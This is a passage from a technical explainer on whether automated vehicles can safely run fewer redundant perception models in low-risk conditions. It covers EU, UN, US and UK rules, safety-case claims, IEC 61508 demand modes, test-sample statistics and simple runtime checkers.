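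Another requirement leaves almost no time to start extra versions after a person appears. At 50 km/h, the car must avoid a collision if a road user enters its lane at least 1.41 seconds ahead of it and was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. The calculation behind these times allows 0.1 seconds to begin emergency braking. In the earlier junction example, extra versions needed 0.7 seconds to give steady results. If they started the moment the person became visible, they would be ready 0.02 seconds before the person entered the lane. If the trigger first waited 0.3 seconds for confirmation, they would be too late. The lower tier must therefore be able to handle this case by itself, or the trigger must act before anyone appears.

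The regulation suggests an overall target of one death in 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. The regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with manual driving in comparable services *and situations*. An authority could reasonably read this as a comparison for each kind of road. Under that reading, a developer could not offset a weak lower tier with a very safe upper one. Aviation regulators take a similar view of landings in fog.

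The 2022 text lists 17 kinds of event that the car must record, including the start of emergency braking, a lane change and a detected collision, but not a change of tier. A developer should record tier changes anyway, because investigators would otherwise struggle to tell how many versions were running before a crash.

These rules are limited in scope. They first covered automated parking and vehicles on set routes or in set areas, and they capped each vehicle type at 1,500 registrations a year. Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, gives that figure from the text of the amendment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that this removed the cap for automated valet parking.

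### Does the AI Act require redundancy?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, is one way developers may achieve robustness, but the article does not require it or any particular number of models.

Article 15 also does not apply directly to AI that serves as a safety component in an approved vehicle. EU vehicle legislation covers these vehicles instead, but the Act requires the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under that legislation. Future approval rules could therefore contain similar wording on redundancy.

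### The United States and the United Kingdom

US federal safety standards cover features such as brakes and crash protection, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes research into how 81 of these standards apply to vehicles with unusual designs, especially automated ones. The research is about whether such vehicles can show that they comply, not how many AI models they should run.

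NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary, and the agency began updating it in July 2026. The comment period runs until July 2027. Possible chapters cover the safety case, remote assistance and testing, but none of the proposed titles mentions redundancy. NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes, but these reports could reveal a failure of a tiered scheme only after a crash.

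The new global regulation does not change this automatically. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of such a text. A country that decides it can't has to notify the UN forum and explain why.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It requires the government to publish safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government has been aiming to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027. The Act sets a standard for how safe vehicles must be but has no rule on how many models they use.

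The table gives the position of each text in early December 2026, with the wording that comes closest to a tiered scheme.

| Text | Status | Closest wording |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018, voluntary | Operating modes, and requirements split between independent elements |
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022, voluntary | Improving or restricting a function where it is weak |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024, voluntary | Choice of architectural measures for AI |
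| ISO/TS 5083 | Published 2025, voluntary | Guidance on safe design and validation |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 | Safety case for the whole system |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted June 2026, needs national rules | Redundancy and diversity in response to failures (June 2026 proposal) |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended March 2026 | Control strategy for particular conditions |
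| EU AI Act | In force, not directly applicable to approved vehicles | Redundancy as one way to achieve robustness |
| US federal guidance | Voluntary, under revision | None on the number of models |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law since 2024, full scheme still to come | None on the number of models |

### Changing a tier after approval

A developer will probably want to adjust the tiers once the cars are on the road, for instance by raising the speed at which a second version starts. In the EU, this could affect the vehicle's approval. Manufacturers must be able to identify the software relevant to approval and show that their update process is safe. Changing a threshold may mean editing only one number in a file, but it can stop the second version from running on thousands of kilometres of road. The developer should therefore treat it as a change to the safety concept and repeat the analysis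 for every situation that moves to a lower tier.

Regulators have not settled how to handle frequent changes to AI systems. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" that would regulate a company's processes for data, training, testing and updates, partly to avoid requiring a new approval each time a model changes. This would make risk tiers easier to adjust, but would also let the manufacturer decide whether driving on a particular road still requires a second model.

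## What would a developer have to prove before using fewer checks in low-risk conditions?

A developer would have to show that the lowest tier is safe enough by itself, that the trigger rarely misses a dangerous situation, and that changing tiers does no harm. The added versions must also fail differently, and the total risk must be acceptable. Tests can support these claims, but they require many trials. Supporting a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 crossings without a miss, and every tier and every change of tier needs its own evidence. A simple checker that always runs can support part of the argument, but the guarantees for the checkers described below cover only stationary obstacles.

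### A chain of claims

UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case with reasoning and evidence for each claim. The third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard lists topics the case must cover, but UL explains that it sets no pass mark for safety. It also prescribes no particular design, so it neither approves nor rules out risk tiers. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* adds that an independent assessor, who may work for the developer, mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. A case can therefore pass the audit even if it relies on a wrong estimate of how often people walk on a quiet road.

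For a tiered scheme, the case could rest on five claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would count | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest tier is safe enough alone | The single version's miss rate on lower-tier roads, checked by people or other sensors | A type of hazard that it misses repeatedly, such as animals at night |
| The trigger rarely misses | A list of dangerous places and moments, compiled without the trigger, and the share for which it fired in time | Failures concentrated at the worst places, such as new junctions |
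| The switch is fast and does no harm | Timed switches with the computer fully loaded and with one version broken | Late outputs, lost tracks or needless braking |
| The added versions fail differently | A count of shared misses on upper-tier hazards | A shared cause, such as training images with few wheelchair users |
| The total risk is acceptable | The sum over all tiers, including trigger failures and false alarms | One tier above its own limit, or a fleet that moves to different roads |

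Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, recommends looking for such defeaters after writing each layer of the argument, while the design can still change. Hawkins cites the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan, which found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and that a careful one would have prevented the loss. Hawkins also separates claims about risk, such as "The trigger fires before 97% of junction hazards", from reasons for confidence in them, such as "The recordings behind this figure are typical of the city", which need evidence of their own.

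How reliable the trigger must be depends on how badly the lower tier would do in its place. In the earlier example, one version missed 1% of hazards and a majority vote of three missed 0.124%. Suppose the developer allows 0.15% at junctions. If the trigger fails for a share *q* of junction hazards, the miss rate is

0.124% + *q* × (1% − 0.124%)

which stays within the limit as long as *q* is below about 3%. About 100 varied junction hazards without a trigger failure would support that with 95% confidence. If the limit were 0.13%, the developer would need about 440. The trigger can therefore be one of the cheaper parts to test, provided that the sample includes the odd places where it is most likely to fail.

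The lowest tier is harder to test, because a car that runs only one version has nothing on board to reveal what that version misses. The developer can run the other versions on recordings afterwards, but hazards that every version misses will stay hidden unless people or a different sensor check the same scenes.

*Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) includes the assumption that perception failures are independent in its list of common mistakes. Another mistake on the list is averaging the outputs of different driving programs. If one program swerves left around an obstacle and another swerves right, a car that follows the average hits the obstacle.

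### Is the protection needed rarely or all the time?

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and the basis of ISO 26262, classifies safety functions by how often they are needed. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) defines three modes. A function in *low demand mode* is needed no more than once a year, and one in *high demand mode* is needed more often. A function in *continuous mode* keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation.

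The targets depend on the mode and on the Safety Integrity Level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

| SIL | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
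| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

The single detector in the lower tier works in continuous mode, because the car relies on it at every moment. The extra versions are harder to classify. The standard counts demands rather than running time, so running for only a few minutes an hour isn't enough to make them count as rarely needed protection.

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* gives the rate of hazardous events for a low-demand function as the chance of failure on demand multiplied by the number of demands. A robotaxi that drives 4,000 hours a year and meets ten junction hazards an hour, as in the earlier example, faces 40,000 demands a year. At that rate, a function that only just met the low-demand target for SIL 3 would fail almost 40 times a year, while one that only just met the high-demand target would fail about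 once in 2,500 years. Using the low-demand column for this robotaxi would therefore overstate the protection by a factor of 100,000.

The two columns match at about one demand a year, since a year has nearly 10,000 hours. Lundteigen and Rausand question whether the border should be there, but a car reaches junctions so much more often than once a year that the border's exact position hardly matters here.

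A function can also run constantly and still be in low demand mode. Intertek's example is a smoke alarm, which senses the air all the time but may never have to sound. A backup that acts only when the main detector misses something could also be in low demand mode. In the earlier example, the main detector misses 100 hazards per 1,000 hours away from junctions. For this robotaxi, that is 400 a year, which puts the backup in high demand mode. If real misses were a thousand times rarer, the backup would have to act less than once a year.

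The main worry would then be a hidden fault in the backup. With regular tests, the average chance that the backup is broken is about half the fault rate multiplied by the time between tests. If a hidden fault occurs once in 10,000 hours, testing every 100 hours leaves a 0.5% chance that the backup is broken when the car needs it. Testing every hour reduces this to 0.005%.

IEC 61508 predates today's learned detectors, and these targets do not specify how to measure a detector's misjudgments. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a third edition.

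### How many crossings without a miss?

If the true chance of a miss is *p* per crossing, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent crossings is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support the claim that *p* is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the developer needs enough crossings that a system exactly at the limit would pass by luck no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 29,956

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 crossings, a car must complete about 30,000 test crossings without a miss, which is three divided by the claimed rate. A good system can still fail this test, because even if its true rate is 1 in 50,000, five times better than the claim, it has only a 55% chance of passing. A longer test that allows a few misses is fairer, but the developer has to choose the length before starting.

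| Misses allowed | Crossings needed | Chance that a system five times better than the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 87% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 93% |

A miss rate per crossing also understates how often the car misses hazards, because most crossings contain none. If one crossing in 50 has a hazard, 1 miss in 10,000 crossings is 1 miss in 200 hazards. Showing that the car misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 *hazards* would take 1.5 million crossings.

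With two tiers, the developer must test four things: the lower tier, the upper tier, the move up and the move down. With three tiers that can each change to any other, there are nine things to test, because there are also six transitions. In general, *n* tiers need *n*² sets of evidence, while fixed redundancy needs one. These tests can overlap, because one drive through a junction tests the move up, the upper tier and the move down, if the logs record each separately. But four claims with 95% confidence each could leave only 80% confidence that all four are true. For 95% overall, a cautious developer needs 98.75% for each claim, which raises the number of trials per claim from 30,000 to about 43,800. Each combination of day or night and wet or dry roads may need that many again.

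Quiet roads are the hardest place to collect evidence. If a car meets a person on an open road once in 1,000 hours, 30,000 such encounters would take 30 million hours of driving. The developer therefore has to use simulation and staged encounters, and then argue that they resemble real ones. These encounters also have to vary, because replaying one scene 30,000 times proves little. Koopman, Kane and Black imagine a system that has accidentally learned from its training data to use people's shirt colour to predict whether they will step into the road. A human test planner would not think to vary shirt colour, so the tests could miss the flaw.

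Road tests are impractical for measuring rarer outcomes. Koopman and Wagner, in *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (2020), estimate that ten million test miles without a serious incident would be a hundred times too few to show that a car is as safe as a typical human driver. Tiering adds to this problem by dividing the same limited evidence among more claims.

### A simple checker beside a complex driver

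The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the Simplex design for control systems. It pairs a complex component with a simple one that engineers can verify, so the complex one needs less testing. Like the safety supervisor described earlier, the simple controller takes over when the machine approaches an unsafe state. A controller that could fully drive a car would have to be another driving system, so researchers have built checkers that guard against one kind of failure.

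Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, put such a checker beside Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The checker groups lidar points by geometry, with no neural network. If it finds an obstacle that Apollo has missed and that the car could hit, it brakes. For the simulated lidar, the researchers proved that it always detects an obstacle of height *y* metres at distance *x* metres if

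*y* ≥ 0.037*x* − 0.034

The obstacle must also be wide enough for the lidar beams to hit it, and the beams must return properly. By this formula, the checker is certain to detect the back of a car, assumed to be 0.75 metres high, from 21 metres away, and a one-metre-tall child from 28 metres. The researchers used the detection distance to calculate a safe speed of 17.71 m/s (about 64 km/h) when the obstacle is the back of a car.

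That speed assumes a delay of only 0.01 seconds before the car brakes at 7.5 m/s². In the researchers' own measurements, the checker's obstacle detection alone took up to 0.038 seconds. With the one-second reaction time used in earlier examples, the safe speed falls to about 42 km/h. In fog, the researchers' rule of thumb lowers the safe speed to roughly a tenth of the clear-weather speed.

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a simulator with a stationary vehicle ahead, at eight starting speeds and ten distances, for 800 runs per configuration. Below the calculated speed limit, the car with injected detection faults did as well as one that braked fully from the start. The checker took about 7 milliseconds on average, compared with 69 for Apollo's main lidar processing. Bansal and colleagues argue that because the checker needs so little computing, a car could carry several copies of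 it and only one of the complex software. But the checker and the complex software ran on the same machine, so the test did not show that the checker would keep working if the complex software crashed. The checker also does nothing if Apollo detects an obstacle but plans the wrong response.

A later version could only stop the car, and often did so for obstacles beside its lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the checker use the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are, so the car eases off the accelerator for an obstacle in the next lane instead of braking hard. The checker can also send the position of a missed obstacle to the driving software, so the software can plan a way around it.

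In 60 runs in the CARLA simulator, the researchers made the driving model ignore a parked obstacle.

| Ten runs each | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 10 | 10 |
| With the earlier checker | 0 | 1 |
| With the checker that uses lane estimates | 0 | 7 |

No car hit the obstacle near the lane. In a separate test with a planner that could accept the checker's warnings, the car completed 29 of 39 routes past an obstacle in its lane.

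Ten runs without a collision are, on their own, compatible with a collision rate of 26%. The argument for the design therefore rests on the proof, which holds only if the obstacles are static, the sensors work, and the lane estimates are correct. The researchers call crossing traffic an open problem, and that includes a pedestrian who walks into the road.

The proof also requires the checker to use only information that neither depends on the obstacle detector nor feeds into it. Lane estimates qualify because they are not computed from obstacle detections, or the reverse. In the tested model, though, a single network produces both from the same camera and lidar data. Low sun could cause errors in both at once, and the new checker would then protect less than the old one. Suppose a lane error leads to an accident 20% of the time, a missed obstacle leads to one 50% of the time, and a lane error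 misleads the checker 50% of the time. When both errors occur, the researchers' formulas give a 60% chance of an accident without a checker, 40% with the new one and 20% with the old one.

### A floor beneath every tier

A checker of this kind could run in every tier, whatever the trigger does. If the trigger failed at a junction, one learned detector and the checker would still be working. The checker would support the claim that the lowest tier is safe enough alone, but only for the obstacles and speeds that its proof covers. The car would also have to drive slowly enough to stop within the checker's detection distance, which would limit its speed on some roads.

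In the example with 20 hazards an hour, using three versions at junctions and one elsewhere left 112.4 misses per 1,000 hours, compared with 24.8 when using three versions everywhere. To close that gap, a checker added to the tiered scheme would have to catch 78% of the remaining misses. No published test shows that it could, since many of those hazards would be moving. The checker also cannot read traffic lights or signs, and a car with three versions everywhere could carry the same checker.

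A floor that only stops the car can leave it stuck. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *COSAFE*, describe two automated cars that meet at an intersection without traffic lights. Each car's safety system makes it give way, and both wait indefinitely. They add a roadside unit that monitors the whole intersection and sends a safe path to any car whose plan is dangerous. In simulations with seven driving systems, this reduced safety violations by 87.8% on average. Because it needs a roadside unit and a working radio link at every such intersection, it is better suited to supplementing a floor than to serving as one.

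### Can the safety argument change while the car is driving?

A safety case describes the roads and the software as they were when the developer wrote it. UL 4600 therefore calls for *safety performance indicators*. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the case.

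A fleet might reject the claim of fewer than 1 miss in 10,000 crossings if it recorded three misses in 5,000. A fleet exactly at the limit would reach that threshold by chance only about 1.4% of the time. One miss would not be enough to reject the claim, because the same fleet would have at least one in 5,000 crossings 39% of the time.

Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, go further and let the system revise its own limits when conditions leave the operational design domain. Their example is an autonomous ship among crewed vessels. Their method, SAVE, works as follows:

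1. Tests before deployment give the chance of moving from each situation to another, or to a failure. A situation might be "several large vessels nearby, collision possible soon".
2. At sea, the system updates these chances from what it observes.
3. It calculates the chance of a failure within the next 50 situations and compares it with a limit.
4. If the chance is too high, the system closes off the worst situation and calculates again, until the limit holds or it has closed off four.

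The researchers tested 20 variants in which conditions had changed enough to break at least one limit. SAVE restored compliance in 14, while a fixed controller did so in none. But the limits were extremely loose. They only required the chance of failure to be below 99% for one kind and below 95% for the other, so a controller could meet both and still fail most of the time.

Closing off a situation also means assuming that the ship is safe there, because in the model a ship that reaches it stays there and can't fail. A real ship has to make a crash stop, which may not work. It must also first recognise what situation it is in, so the method fails if a vessel goes undetected, just as many triggers fail if a pedestrian does.

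A tiered car could use a restricted form of this idea. If misses on a street exceed the threshold, the fleet could move that street to the upper tier at once, since running more versions there needs little new proof as long as the computer can handle them. People should review the evidence before the fleet moves a street down. Otherwise, a detector that misses pedestrians could make a street look empty, leading the fleet to run fewer checks on that detector.

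### Fixed or tiered?

The main argument for fixed redundancy is simplicity. A car that always runs three versions has no trigger to fail and no idle version that may have broken unnoticed, and the developer has only one arrangement to test instead of four or nine. Running all three versions on every road also gives the developer a steady record of their disagreements on quiet roads, where evidence is scarce.

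The best reply is that heat may prevent the car from running three versions for hours. A car with fixed redundancy would then have to run either two versions or three small ones. Khemani and colleagues found that small models can miss far more pedestrians and cyclists than larger ones.

The argument for tiers is that a car can run more versions for a short time than it can continuously. Suppose it can run two all the time and a third for a few minutes. By the earlier figures, two versions miss 0.108% of hazards if either can raise the alarm, but also react to 1.99% of harmless objects. Adding the third version at junctions and taking a majority vote raises misses slightly, to 0.124%, but cuts false alarms to 0.030% if those are independent. The third version would therefore mostly reduce needless braking, which affects passengers and following traffic.

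A supporter of fixed redundancy could argue that there are simpler ways to get that benefit. The car could slow gently when one version raises the alarm and brake hard only when both agree. Or the developer could spend the money for the part-time third version on a sensor or a simple checker that runs all the time. Tiered redundancy is the better choice only if the third version still prevents enough harm after the developer has tried those options, and if its benefit exceeds the harm caused when the trigger fails to start it.
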